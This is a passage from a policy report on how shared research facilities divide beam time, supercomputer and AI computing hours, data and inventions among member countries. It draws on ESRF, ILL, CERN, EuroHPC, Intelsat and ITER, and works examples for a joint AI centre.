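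The preference didn't remove the Nordic surplus, probably because it left four fifths of the time protected. If Nordic scientists would win 6 per cent of the time on merit, they get about 4.8 per cent from that protected share, even if they win nothing in the rest. The fee therefore had to offset much of the surplus. For 2011 the consortium owed a regular contribution of 3.47 million euros plus 541,000 for its overuse in 2009, when its scientists received 950 shifts, or 5.9 per cent of the total.

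A 4 per cent share would have been about 644 shifts, so the regular contribution worked out at roughly 5,400 euros a shift. The surcharge for the other 306 shifts was about 1,770 euros each. This reduced the subsidy but did not end it, as the Nordic countries still paid 22 per cent less per shift than a member that used exactly its share. These figures compare a 2011 bill with 2009 use, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in years.

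NORDSYNC then had to decide which of its members should pay. Until 2007 the four had fixed percentages. Under the renewed contract, they recalculated them every three years from each country's actual use:

| | Until 2007 | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28.5% | 19.9% | 21.9% |
| Finland | 16% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| Norway | 14% | 25.6% | 18.6% |
| Sweden | 41.5% | 38.6% | 45.9% |

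This arrangement applies Intelsat's principle within a single member. Norway's share of the bill rose by more than 80% in one step, then fell by about a quarter. A small country can find such swings hard to budget for, even with a three-year average, but NordForsk found that the consortium handled the change and the overuse fees by consensus.

Spain chose not to pay for its overuse, so ESRF held its scientists to 4 per cent of beam time. Britain and Italy had to reduce their contributions for 2011 to 2013, and the Council capped Britain's use at 10.32 per cent and Italy's at 13.41 per cent. The Nordic delegation warned that it wouldn't automatically pay if these caps pushed its own use above 6 per cent. Its objection was reasonable, because time that one member's scientists lose goes to another member, which may then be billed for it.

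The Nordic share has since risen to 5 per cent. If the margin of one eighth still applies, the consortium can now use about 5.6 per cent before it owes extra. Other countries have also pooled their memberships. Belgium and the Netherlands jointly hold 5.8 per cent of ESRF, and BELSPO, the Belgian science policy office, records that Belgium joined ILL in a consortium with Sweden in 2008. Pooling gives small countries a seat they couldn't afford separately, and one member's surplus can offset another's shortfall.

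Beam time was also only part of what the Nordic countries got from ESRF membership. ESRF compares the contracts each country's firms win with what the country pays, and the Nordic ratio was only about 0.6 between 2005 and early 2008. Swedish officials could therefore have a valid complaint about German contracts even if German officials had a valid complaint about Nordic beam time.

### What balance costs in quality

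Supporters of allocating beam time purely on merit argue that any correction to the ranking gives time to a weaker proposal. Governments answer that they can't justify paying year after year for a facility that mostly serves other countries' scientists. How much the correction lowers quality depends on how far down the ranking the facility has to go.

Suppose a beamline has 100 shifts and the facility allocates the first 80 on merit alone. A Swedish team graded 4.3 and an Italian team graded 4.1 both want the last 20, and Italy has used less than its share. If the algorithm adds 0.3 to the Italian grade, the Italian team gets the shifts, so Italy in effect has a lower cut-off than Sweden. The grade on those shifts falls by 0.2, and the beamline's average grade falls by 0.04. If the rules instead required exact balance and the best remaining Italian proposal had a grade of 2.8, the average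 would fall by 0.3, more than seven times as much.

ESRF judged that its correction caused no significant loss of scientific quality, because peer review is too uncertain to separate proposals with similar grades. That is plausible for a small correction near the cut-off, but NordForsk reports ESRF's opinion without any measurement to support it. A proper test would compare the results of experiments admitted through the preference with those of the teams they displaced. Even that would be difficult, because the displaced teams would need to have done their work elsewhere.

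The scientists NordForsk interviewed thought it fair to help countries that used less than average. But they worried that capping countries that had cut their payments might make teams from those countries less attractive partners, however good their science. Counting by proposer strengthens this effect, because every colleague from a capped country uses up part of the cap.

National balance can also hide differences between fields. In 2023 ESRF granted 83 per cent of the shifts requested for structural biology but only 32 per cent of those for environmental research. A country whose scientists concentrate on the environment could have a low return even if their proposals were as good as those from other countries. Adding an instrument may be a better remedy than favouring that country, which would only move the shortage to other members.

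Under the voting rules NordForsk described, a change in the time-sharing policy needs the support of members holding two thirds of ESRF's capital, and no more than half of the members may vote against it. France, Germany and Italy currently hold 64.7 per cent together, so they fall just short of passing a stricter rule by themselves. This gives smaller members some protection if the large ones feel they are getting too little beam time.

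### Fixed shares at ALMA and open access at CERN

ALMA's partners agreed on their shares of observing time in advance. Chile, the host, gets 10 per cent in return for the site. The others divide the remaining 90 per cent according to their part in the project, so Europe and North America each get 33.75 per cent of the total and East Asia gets 22.5 per cent.

Merit still decides which projects get those hours. Reviewers rank all the proposals together, and the observatory then works down the list while keeping each region near its share. Partners know what they will receive and need no overuse fee. But if one region's astronomers ask for six times their share and another's ask for twice theirs, some rejected proposals from the first region will be better than some accepted ones from the second. Large regions reduce this problem. Europe's share isn't split by country, so a strong Dutch proposal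 can get time that would otherwise have gone to a weaker Spanish one.

ESRF has a similar arrangement for members that build their own equipment. Groups of partners run thirteen of its beamlines and can give priority to their own scientists, but must keep a third of the time for the open competition. Britain pays about 1.7 million euros a year for one such beamline, XMaS, on top of its membership fee of roughly 9.5 million. A member that needs guaranteed time can therefore buy it without asking the others to change the general rule. At ILL, partners that run their own instruments typically give half the time to the general programme.

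CERN's committees choose experiments for their scientific merit and feasibility, not according to how much each country pays. Germany contributes 20.4 per cent of the member states' 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026 and Serbia 0.3 per cent, but neither share sets a quota for the country's physicists. Groups from non-member countries can also take part. The International Committee for Future Accelerators, which brings together the main laboratories in the field, has long recommended that a team's nationality should not affect its chances. It also recommended that laboratories not charge visiting teams for running the accelerator.

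One reason is that European physicists use accelerators in America and Japan on the same terms, so each region gets back some of what it gives. The arrangement becomes harder to defend if one region stops building machines but keeps using everyone else's.

Whether the output can be shared matters more. Thousands of physicists in one collaboration study the same collisions, and another university can join the analysis without reducing the data available to the others. But when an ESRF shift goes to a Danish team, no one else can use it. X-ray lasers lie somewhere in between. They can serve relatively few experiments, and NordForsk expected larger teams to form around each experiment, making it harder to attribute to particular people. European XFEL's *Proposal Review Panels* says that the facility grants access for non-confidential research on the basis of peer review.

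Under CERN's open access policy, the groups in an experiment still build parts of its detector and share its running costs. Russia, which was never a member state, paid about 4.5 per cent of the running costs of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, or 2.3 million francs a year, according to The Moscow Times (2024). That equals less than 0.2 per cent of what the member states now pay CERN. The members pay for nearly all of the accelerator, and they accept this because open access brings in people and equipment that they would otherwise lack.

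### Places for non-members

Both Grenoble facilities give limited access to researchers based in non-member countries. At ILL, at least two thirds of the proposers, not counting ILL staff, must work in member countries. A team that falls short can still get time from the director's discretionary reserve if its proposal is exceptional. At ESRF, researchers from non-member countries can join a team from a member country or compete for a small quota that management controls. ESRF's *Users from Non-Contracting Party Countries* limits the quota to proposals of exceptional quality or to technical advances that would benefit ESRF and other synchrotrons.

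Reserving some beam time for scientists from non-member countries lets in very good science without making membership pointless. If outsiders could compete freely, a government might reasonably stop paying and leave its scientists to win time on merit. Another sponsor can also cover the cost of outside users. CORDIS describes an EU-funded project that allocates ILL time to users from non-member countries after peer review. Companies that want to keep their results secret can buy time at ESRF at market value, plus a 20 per cent surcharge if they are from outside the member states.

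ILL has been more generous to Canada, which is expected to invest in the facility. neutrons.ca's *Institut Laue-Langevin* reports that Canadian researchers will receive beam time in proportion to that investment, and that ILL treats them like members in the meantime. This helps build a group of users before the first payment. A drafter who copies this arrangement should set a date on which the privilege ends if the money hasn't arrived.

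### When a member is suspended

Russia acquired a 6 per cent share of the ESRF company when it joined. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the other members met without Russia, which had declined to take part. They suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes, invitations to Russian organisations to sit on advisory bodies, and ESRF's participation in Russian events (ESRF, 2022). The announced suspensions didn't include Russia's shareholding, its vote or its scientists' right to apply for beam time.

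Travel restrictions had already limited that right in practice. In a message of 4 March, ESRF (2022) told a Russian team with an experiment due in April that visits from Russian laboratories had stopped because the EU had closed its airspace to Russian flights. ESRF offered to look into running the experiment remotely or postponing it. Russians who worked at laboratories elsewhere could still come.

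ESRF still lists Russia as a member with a 6 per cent share, but the listing does not prove that Russia has paid. At the rate Britain pays, 6 per cent would be worth about 5.4 million euros a year. In 2025 the Council ordered a cut of 5 million euros a year in operating costs. ESRF is withdrawing two beamlines from the public programme, halving the time on two more and closing for seven days a year. ESRF's *Important Update* (2025) attributes the cut to a difficult economic climate and does not mention Russia. But a facility that lost a 6 per cent member and found nobody to replace its contribution would face a cut of roughly the same size.

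Removing a member is difficult under ESRF's voting rules. A change in the number of members requires votes representing at least two thirds of the capital and no vote against, so a member can block its own removal by attending and voting no. CERN could end its cooperation with Russia more easily because Russia was not a member. CERN's cooperation agreements with non-member countries normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. The CERN Council let the Russian agreement expire on 30 November 2024, and CERN announced that all relations with Russian institutions would end on that date.

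Russia paid CERN through 2022 and part of 2023, then stopped, Swissinfo reports. It had also promised 40 million francs towards an upgrade of the collider. CERN said it would cover that gap itself, member states would take over Russia's yearly payments, and it expected no delay. CERN could absorb the loss because Russia's contribution was small compared with what its member states paid. A facility with only three or four main funders might not be able to absorb the loss of one.

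An agreement should therefore specify separately how suspension affects a member's payments, votes and access. It should also specify how to count the beam time a suspended member can't use. Under a rule like ESRF's, a member whose scientists can't travel will appear to have used too little beam time, so the algorithm would give its proposals preference just when the other members had decided to reduce their cooperation with it.

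## Formulas for dividing computing time

Software can split a computer among many users at once and reassign its chips within minutes, so members of a joint AI project have more ways to share computing time than the Grenoble facilities have to share beam time. The closest existing example is Europe's network of jointly funded supercomputers.

### How EuroHPC divides a machine

The EU created the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) in 2018 to buy and operate supercomputers. Its board includes the European Commission, 37 states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC divides each machine's time between the EU and the host's side according to how much each contributed, and projects compete for the EU's share.

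A 2021 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets the rules for the split. On a top-class machine, the EU's share of the time equals its share of the total cost, including running costs, up to a maximum of 50 per cent. On a mid-range machine the maximum is 35 per cent. The host state gets the rest. If a consortium of states hosts the machine, its members decide how to divide their part. For example, if a top-class machine costs 500 million euros over its life and the EU pays 200 million, the EU gets 40 per cent of the time and the host's side gets 60 per cent. EuroHPC allocates 35 per cent of the capacity of Karolina, a Czech machine, through its calls for projects, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*.

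Researchers in any EU country, including the host, and in countries associated with the relevant EU programmes can apply for the EU's portion. If the host country's researchers win a tenth of the EU's time in the example, their country gets 64 per cent of the machine's time after paying for 60 per cent. A country that hosts no machine depends entirely on winning these competitions. A state with a top-class or mid-range machine must normally wait five years before it can bid for another, which spreads the benefits of hosting.

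According to EuroHPC JU's *Regular Access Mode*, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals for large scientific projects on scientific and technical excellence. Use is free for public bodies and for small firms' own innovation work. Other companies can buy time for commercial purposes at market prices, but they may take no more than 20 per cent of the EU's portion. EuroHPC puts the income towards its operating costs.

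The board can also reserve time for projects it considers strategic. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, in autumn 2026 it selected Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital model of the planet, to receive time in 2027 and 2028. In an emergency, the EU can ask for direct access, which EuroHPC must grant.

EuroHPC sets no national quotas for the EU's portion. The board must monitor how much time goes to each country, and it may help weaker users improve their skills or move time between categories of user. This is milder than the ESRF's correction, which favours proposals from countries below their share. PRACE, an older partnership that gave scientists access to European supercomputers, disclosed more. Its council agreed unanimously to publish each country's percentage of projects and of hours. PRACE (2023) used a "mixed metric" to assign projects to countries. A new agreement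 should also require these percentages to be published, because members will otherwise compile their own figures and argue about the method.

### What the AI Factories changed

EuroHPC's early allocations went mostly to traditional scientific computing. Slides by EuroHPC JU from around late 2024 show 90 million node hours awarded through three types of call. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. The 75 largest projects received 63 million of these hours, while 25 projects in AI and data analysis received 1 million in total. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) reports that the total across all calls had passed 145 million node hours for 2,334 projects by October 2025.

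The EU then added AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with training, data and technical support. By March 2026 EuroHPC had selected 19, and it expected the largest to have about 25,000 advanced processors each. The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running a factory's supercomputer, according to the Council of the European Union.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30 per cent of the EU's computing time to go to industrial AI and up to 25 per cent to AI in science. On a machine where the EU holds half the time, this comes to 15 per cent and 12.5 per cent of the machine's total time. Both figures are upper limits, so neither group is guaranteed any time.

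Decisions also became much faster for AI users:

| Type of request | Deadlines | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-scale science | twice a year | 6 months |
| Regular science | twice a year | 4 months |
| AI in collaborative science projects | bimonthly | 1 month |
| Industrial AI, over 50,000 chip-hours | twice a month | after each deadline |
| Industrial AI, up to 50,000 chip-hours | none | rolling |

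The last two rows combine the deadlines in EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* with the size limits that Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, gives for AI Factory access. A project that can apply at any time has to finish within three months. Using 50,000 hours evenly over that time would keep about 23 chips running around the clock. That is enough to adapt an existing model for a company's own use, but far too few to train a leading one.

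First come, first served allows quick decisions, but it favours organisations with staff ready to write an application, and it gives a strong project no advantage over a weak one submitted a day earlier. This is reasonable for small requests, since a four-month review could cost more than the computing time is worth. For a request that would take up much of a machine, members will want projects ranked.

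An evaluation study quoted by the Council of the European Union found EuroHPC particularly effective at giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to its supercomputers. This finding concerns overall access, so a few countries could still have won most of the hours. Demand also varies within machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* warns applicants that heavy demand may limit the availability of some partitions, the sections of a divided computer.

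### The gigafactory formula

The planned AI gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 advanced processors, and EuroHPC estimates that each would cost 4 to 5 billion euros. Private consortia would build and run them with public support. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the terms. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match that contribution. The consortium pays the remaining capital and all the running costs. The EU and the states get access time in proportion to their capital contributions.

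Suppose the equipment costs 4 billion euros and running it costs 400 million a year for five years, for a total of 6 billion. The EU and the states each contribute 680 million, 17 per cent of the equipment cost, and each get 17 per cent of the time. The consortium pays the remaining 4.64 billion, 77 per cent of the total, for 66 per cent of the time. On EuroHPC's top-class supercomputers, by contrast, running costs count towards the shares. A consortium may still accept these terms because public money reduces its risk at the start, but a drafter should calculate shares of the whole cost before agreeing to divide time by capital alone.

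The EU can instead promise to buy access time worth up to 17 per cent of the capital cost. If it bought at full cost, it would get only 11.3 per cent of the hours for the same 680 million, because the price of each hour includes running costs. The states insisted on this wording to spare the consortia an extra burden, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The two routes look equivalent in the text, but the other one would give the EU about half as many hours again.

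The states' other amendments clarified who gets access and for how long, strengthened safeguards against outside participants, and allowed a gigafactory to be spread over several sites or countries, provided one site is full size. Under their draft, each state's votes on a gigafactory's oversight would be based on the money it had committed to that gigafactory. A state that financed no gigafactory would have no guaranteed time and no vote on oversight, though its researchers could still apply for the EU's hours.

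A state may donate some of its own time to EuroHPC, mainly for start-ups and small firms, but the donation doesn't count as a contribution, so few states are likely to give much. If the consortium eventually takes over the EU's part of the equipment, it gives computing time in return for the remaining value, which avoids a cash settlement like Intelsat's.

EuroHPC had planned to open the call for gigafactories in spring 2026, but it opened on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over 10 billion euros of public money and another 20 billion from private investors for seven sites. This fits the formula, since two public shares of 17 per cent each of 30 billion come to 10.2 billion. But Stan (2026), in *Europe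 opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about 1 billion was committed. If public bodies paid only 1 billion of the 30 billion in capital, they would be entitled to about 3 per cent of the computing time instead of 34.

### Dividing 10,000 chips

Suppose the three members from the earlier example, A, B and C, build a joint AI centre with 10,000 chips, contributing 60, 25 and 15 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the centre has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. The members set aside 70 per cent for joint training, safety testing and upkeep, much as the space station partners set aside power and crew time for the station itself. This leaves 26.3 million chip-hours for the members' own projects.

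The table gives each member's hours in millions, first with a floor of 5 million for the smallest member and then with the set-aside raised to 75 per cent.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% set aside, shares by contribution | 15.8 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 26.3 |
| 70% set aside, floor of 5 million hours | 15.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 26.3 |
| 75% set aside, floor of 5 million hours | 11.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 21.9 |
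| 75% set aside, floor of 19% of the pool | 12.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 21.9 |

Under the floor, C gets 5 million hours, and A and B divide the remaining 21.3 million in the ratio of 60 to 25. C gains 1.06 million hours, 0.75 million from A and 0.31 million from B. C then gets a third more hours per unit contributed than A and B do. They may consider this a fair exchange for having a third member, particularly if C offers electricity or a site they couldn't find elsewhere.

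Raising the set-aside by five points takes 4.4 million hours from the members, about four times as many as the floor moves. The text should therefore cap the set-aside and require the same majority to change it as to change the shares.

A floor in hours also causes problems when the pool shrinks. With 75 per cent set aside, B would fall just below 5 million hours, so the floor would apply to it too, and B would get no more than C despite contributing far more. A floor of 19 per cent of the pool gives C nearly the same amount in a normal year and keeps B ahead of C when the pool is smaller. C bears more risk this way. If it needs a fixed minimum for a public service, it could have a smaller floor in hours, such as 3 million, and take the rest as a percentage.

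### Fair-share scheduling

An annual allocation doesn't determine whose job runs next. Operators could give each member its own chips, but those chips would sit idle whenever that member had no work. With fair-share scheduling, all members use one pool, and software lowers the priority of those who have recently used more than their share. Slurm, an open-source scheduler that many supercomputers use, offers a version with the formula

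F = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the member's agreed share, U is its share of recent use, and F is its priority. A member that has used nothing has a priority of 1, and one that has used exactly its share has 0.5. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give each member its share S.
2. Record the chip-hours each member uses, and let old use fade. With a half-life of a month, an hour used a month ago counts half as much as an hour used today.
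3. Divide each member's faded use by everyone's total to get U.
4. Calculate F for every member with a job waiting.
5. Start the job of the member with the highest F if enough chips are free, then update the records and repeat.

Suppose A, B and C have shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, and last month they used 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the pool. Their priorities are now 0.56, 0.57 and 0.25. C's jobs wait whenever A or B has work, but C can still use chips that nobody else wants. Suppose C then uses nothing for a month while A uses 70 per cent and B uses 30. The first month's use now counts half as much as the second's, so C's share of recent use drops to 10 per cent and its priority rises to 0.63. A and B are both at about 0.48, so C's jobs go first.

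Fair-share scheduling keeps a machine busy, but it doesn't guarantee any member a yearly total. The scheduler discounts C's past low use as quickly as A's past heavy use. If C needs one large training run a year and runs nothing for eleven months, it starts the twelfth with high priority but can't recover the millions of hours it didn't use. A longer half-life would preserve C's advantage for longer, but a member that used the machine heavily in spring would then have low priority through the summer. For members with irregular needs, the agreement should combine fair-share scheduling with reservations booked months ahead.

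Members can also apply the same procedure within their own shares. For example, C can divide its 15 per cent between a university and a health ministry. If the university overuses its part, the ministry gets priority over it, and A and B are not affected. The joint board therefore does not have to settle disputes within a member.

### Users who need different things

Some jobs need many chips and little memory, while others need the opposite. If a formula divides only chip-hours, a member using a few chips can fill the machine's memory and leave the remaining chips useless to everyone else. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia, Hindman and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method that identifies the resource of which each user holds the largest share, called the user's dominant resource, and makes these largest shares as equal as possible.

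1. For each user, calculate what fraction of the total chips and of the total memory its jobs hold.
2. Take the larger fraction as the user's dominant share.
3. Start the next job of the user with the smallest dominant share, if the job fits.
4. Recalculate and repeat until no more jobs fit.

Suppose B and C have equal claims to a partition with 3,000 chips and 1,200 terabytes of memory. B trains models, and each of its jobs needs 100 chips and 10 terabytes. C analyses large datasets, and each of its jobs needs 10 chips and 40 terabytes. One B job takes a thirtieth of the chips, and one C job takes a thirtieth of the memory, so the scheduler starts their jobs alternately. The memory runs out when each has 24 jobs running.

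| | Chips | Memory | Jobs running |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, with half of everything | 1,500 | 600 TB | 15 |
| C, with half of everything | 1,500 | 600 TB | 15 |
| B, with dominant resource fairness | 2,400 | 240 TB | 24 |
| C, with dominant resource fairness | 240 | 960 TB | 24 |

Under the equal split, B couldn't use most of its memory and C couldn't use most of its chips. Now each runs 60 per cent more jobs, and each has 80 per cent of the resource it needs most.

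Ghodsi and colleagues proved that in their model no user does worse than it would with an equal slice of every resource, and no user would prefer another's allocation. Users also gain nothing by exaggerating their needs. If B claimed to need 30 terabytes for each job instead of 10, the memory would run out after 17 jobs each, and B would lose 7 jobs. This deterrent matters between governments because the members of a joint facility can't easily check one another's technical requirements. But C would also lose 7 jobs because of B's false claim, so a member that cares about relative gains might not be deterred.

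When members have unequal claims, the scheduler divides each member's dominant share by its agreed percentage before comparing the results. This method is useful only if members need different mixes of resources. If every member mostly trains models and runs out of chips first, it gives the same result as dividing the chips. The calculation also includes only what members hold now, so giving a member credit for using less in the past requires the fair-share record as well.

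### When equal hours have unequal value

If the centre's new chips do three times as much work per hour as its old ones, 5 million hours on the new chips are worth 15 million on the old. Members can convert hours at a published rate, but the rate will depend on the kind of work they use to test the chips, and each member will favour the test that suits it. Giving every member the same percentage of each type of chip avoids this argument, though a small member may get too little time on the new chips to be useful. When EuroHPC upgrades a machine, the EU's share of the added time is proportional to what it paid towards the upgrade. A rule like this encourages members to invest, but it also lets the richest member buy the best chips for itself.

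How many chips a member can use at once, and for how long, also matters, because training a model usually requires many chips working together without long interruptions. C's 5 million hours a year are equivalent to 571 chips running constantly. If C wants to train a model on 3,000 chips for 60 days, it needs 4.32 million hours, which is within its allocation. But that would take the members' whole pool of chips, so A and B would have to stop work for two months. On its own 571 chips, C would need 315 days, even if the job ran just as efficiently on fewer machines.

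The members could settle this by taking turns to book large blocks and agreeing that the joint training programme will lend chips to fill the gap. If joint training lends 2,000 of its 7,000 chips for those 60 days, A and B keep 2,000 chips between them while C has its 3,000. The centre then repays the loan of 2.88 million hours from the members' pool later in the year. A small member should ask for a guaranteed block size as well as guaranteed hours, since it will seldom have enough influence to arrange such a loan case by case.

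Annual totals of computing hours don't show differences in queue position. Two members may each get all their hours over a year, although one waits two days for a job to start and the other waits three weeks. Researchers test an idea, look at the result and try again, so the member with the shorter wait makes many more attempts.

### The price of a delay

A late hour is worth less when everyone else's capacity is growing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, rose 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips were the main reason. If a member receives a fixed amount of such capacity a year late, that amount is only 22 per cent as large relative to the world total as it would have been on time. With steady growth, shorter delays have the following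 cost:

| Delay | Remaining relative value | Late hours that equal one on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 1.14 |
| 3 months | 68% | 1.46 |
| 6 months | 47% | 2.14 |
| 1 year | 22% | 4.60 |

To make up for a full year's delay, the centre would owe C 23 million hours instead of 5 million. That is almost the members' entire annual pool, so hours can't compensate for a long delay. The host should instead start every member's access on the same day, or lend a member equivalent capacity elsewhere until its own is ready. The centre can make up for delays of a few weeks or months at the rates in the table. If it owes C 400,000 hours in March but doesn't deliver until June, it should deliver about 586,000.

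The order in which members use their time during the year matters for the same reason. If A had the first half of the year and C the second, C's hours would come six months later on average and lose more than half their relative value, although the yearly accounts would balance. By this measure, EuroHPC's six-month review of the largest scientific projects also makes the computing time much less valuable to anyone racing a competitor.

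This loss applies to a member's position relative to others. A hospital that uses the centre to read scans gets the same medical benefit from an hour in June as from one in March, except for the patients who had to wait. Epoch AI expects growth in capacity to slow. If capacity only doubled each year, a year's delay would reduce the relative value by half instead of 78 per cent. The agreement should therefore link the repayment rate to a published estimate that members update each year.

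### Signs that the division is failing

Unused time is the easiest failure to detect. By the end of June, member C should have used about 2.5 million of its 5 million hours. If it has used only 500,000, it may lack trained staff or be saving its hours for a project that isn't ready. The accounts should list hours that a member never requested separately from hours that it requested but didn't get, since only the latter are the operator's fault.

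Members who save their hours rush to use them at the end of the year. The members' pool can supply only 2.19 million hours in December. If each member has kept back a fifth of its allocation, together they will ask for 5.3 million, and at least 3 million will go unused. The warning signs are idle chips in spring, longer queues each autumn and a burst of low-value jobs just before the deadline. Quarterly allocations help, as long as a member can carry hours forward when it has booked a block in advance. A few weeks before any other unclaimed hours expire, the centre can offer them to the remaining members.

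A host can favour its own users without changing anyone's percentage. It may start their jobs sooner, run them on newer chips, interrupt them less often or schedule maintenance on days that its partners have booked. To detect this, members should compare each member's waiting times, chip types and cancellations for jobs of the same size and priority. If the host's jobs typically wait four hours and C's wait thirty, the host should have to explain the difference.

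EuroHPC's supercomputer hosts must have a certified audit of running costs and users' access times, and they report to the board by 31 January each year. The yearly report required for gigafactories covers only the EU's own time, so readers can check that the EU received its hours but not whether the consortium's users got better service. Members of a joint AI project should insist on records for every user, including the host and any company that operates the centre. Officials can give sensitive jobs code numbers, because an auditor needs to know when a job ran and on which chips, but not its purpose.

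Joint training can use up some of the members' time even if everyone acts in good faith. If a training run pushes the 70 per cent reserve a tenth over budget, the extra 6.1 million hours take 23 per cent of the members' pool. Members can detect this when their share of all the hours delivered falls below 30 per cent. A lead partner might also book its own experiments as safety testing, in which case the reserve would contain jobs whose results the other members never receive.

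The members may still want to finish an expensive run, because all of them could benefit from a better model. But the project's managers should have to ask before taking much extra time. The agreement could let them exceed the reserve by 2 or 3 per cent on their own authority and require a vote for anything more. They should return any borrowed hours at the rates for delay, starting with members whose bookings were cancelled.

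## Sharing data, inventions and access to trained models

The formulas for dividing hours don't suit outputs such as data, inventions and trained models, which one member can use without leaving less for the others. Science facilities mostly control access to data by time, whereas Intelsat and the fusion project ITER set different terms for different uses of an invention. A joint AI project can use both methods for its models.

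### Exclusive periods for data

At both Grenoble facilities, a team that runs a publicly funded experiment has exclusive access to the data for three years. In its current policy, ESRF (2024) makes this period renewable and then opens the data to anyone who credits the source. Companies that pay for confidential beam time keep their data closed unless they ask ESRF to release them. ILL has applied its three-year rule since October 2012 and extends the period to five years if nobody asks for the data, according to ILL's *Data Management*.

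The exclusive period belongs to the team and gives no direct benefit to the countries that pay for the facility. A German scientist outside the team waits as long as one from a country that contributes nothing. German membership helps only earlier, by putting more Germans on teams. Giving the team exclusive access suits basic research, where a small team needs time to publish before larger groups that can analyse the data faster get access. A drafter who also wants to favour paying members could add a middle stage, such as one year for the team, two more for all scientists in member countries, and open access after that.

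The experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider wait longer to release their research data. Under CERN's (2020) policy, their papers are free to read immediately, and they provide simplified datasets for teaching. They aim to start releasing the calibrated data that physicists need for research within five years of the end of a run, or period of data-taking. They release all of these data when the collaboration closes. They share only samples of the raw data, because outsiders could not interpret raw data without detailed knowledge of the detector and enormous computing resources. An experiment may also hold back data that its own members are still analysing.

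CMS, one of the collider's large detectors, had a more exact timetable. Carrera (2021) reports in *LHC experiments and their Open Data* that half the data would be released after six years and all of it within ten, but that the collaboration's board has to approve each release and can change the dates. The board could therefore keep postponing a release, so members who count on the data should ask for a final date that it cannot move.

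Sharing data also costs money, even though one member's use leaves the data intact for the others. ESRF's experiments produced 3.6 million gigabytes of raw data in 2023. Four full-time staff manage the data, and ESRF commits to keeping the data for ten years at most, according to ESRF's *10 years of Open Data management effort* (2024). An agreement that promises open data should include the archive in the common operating costs.

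### Inventions at Intelsat and on the space station

Article 17 of Intelsat's 1971 Operating Agreement covered inventions and technical information from research that Intelsat did or paid for. Members, and companies in their countries, could use these free of charge for the satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree on fair and reasonable terms with the owner. The owner was normally the contractor, because Intelsat let contractors keep their patents and took only a right to use the inventions and information.

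If a Californian company developed a better amplifier under an Intelsat contract, Canada's telephone company could build it into a ground station without paying. A Canadian manufacturer that wanted to use it in television transmitters needed a licence. A European company bidding to build the next Intelsat satellite could use the amplifier free, which helped it compete with the Californian company. But the Europeans had to pay to use it in a regional satellite system of their own. The rule therefore gave the allies more help with work on the joint network than with building separate systems.

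If a member could not use a new invention without an older one that the contractor had brought to the job, Intelsat had to secure access to the older one too, but on fair and reasonable terms instead of free. Its board could approve exceptions if insisting on the usual terms would have harmed the organisation. The two sides had to agree on the price for outside uses themselves, so a new agreement should name someone to set the price if they can't.

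Under the 1998 space station treaty, an invention made in a module counts as made in the territory of the partner that registered the module. Work in NASA's laboratory therefore falls under American patent law and work in Japan's under Japanese law, wherever the researcher comes from. For ESA's laboratory, any participating European state may treat the work as done on its own territory. Ownership of the invention depends on the applicable national law and the researcher's contracts, not on location alone.

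Canada is at a slight disadvantage under this rule. NASA and ESA list its hardware as a robot arm, the base that carries it and a smaller robot for delicate work. None of these is a laboratory, so Canadian researchers do their laboratory work under another partner's patent law.

A rule based on location would not suit a model that members train in data centres in several countries at once. The members could instead choose one country's law for all the project's work. They could also have the project own what its staff create and license it to every member, as ITER does.

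### ITER: unequal payments, equal knowledge

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. ITER gives Europe's share of the construction cost as 45.6 per cent and each other member's as 9.1 per cent. These figures add up to 100.2 per cent, so they are not exact, but Europe pays about five times as much as any other member. Its share is due to fall to 34 per cent once the reactor is running.

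According to ITER, each member pays part of the cost and receives all the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates. The American project office, US ITER, makes the same case to the American public in a page titled *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*.

The details are less simple than the slogan. In the treaty, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), the members promise to share benefits equally only for fusion research. They divide other benefits "on an equitable basis", which leaves room for argument. The terms for an invention depend on its use, as they did at Intelsat:

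| Use of an invention from the project | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own purpose | free | free for publicly funded fusion research |
| Commercial use in the same field | fair and reasonable terms | terms at least as good as any outsider gets |
| Use in another field | fair and reasonable terms | up to the owner, with encouragement to make a deal |

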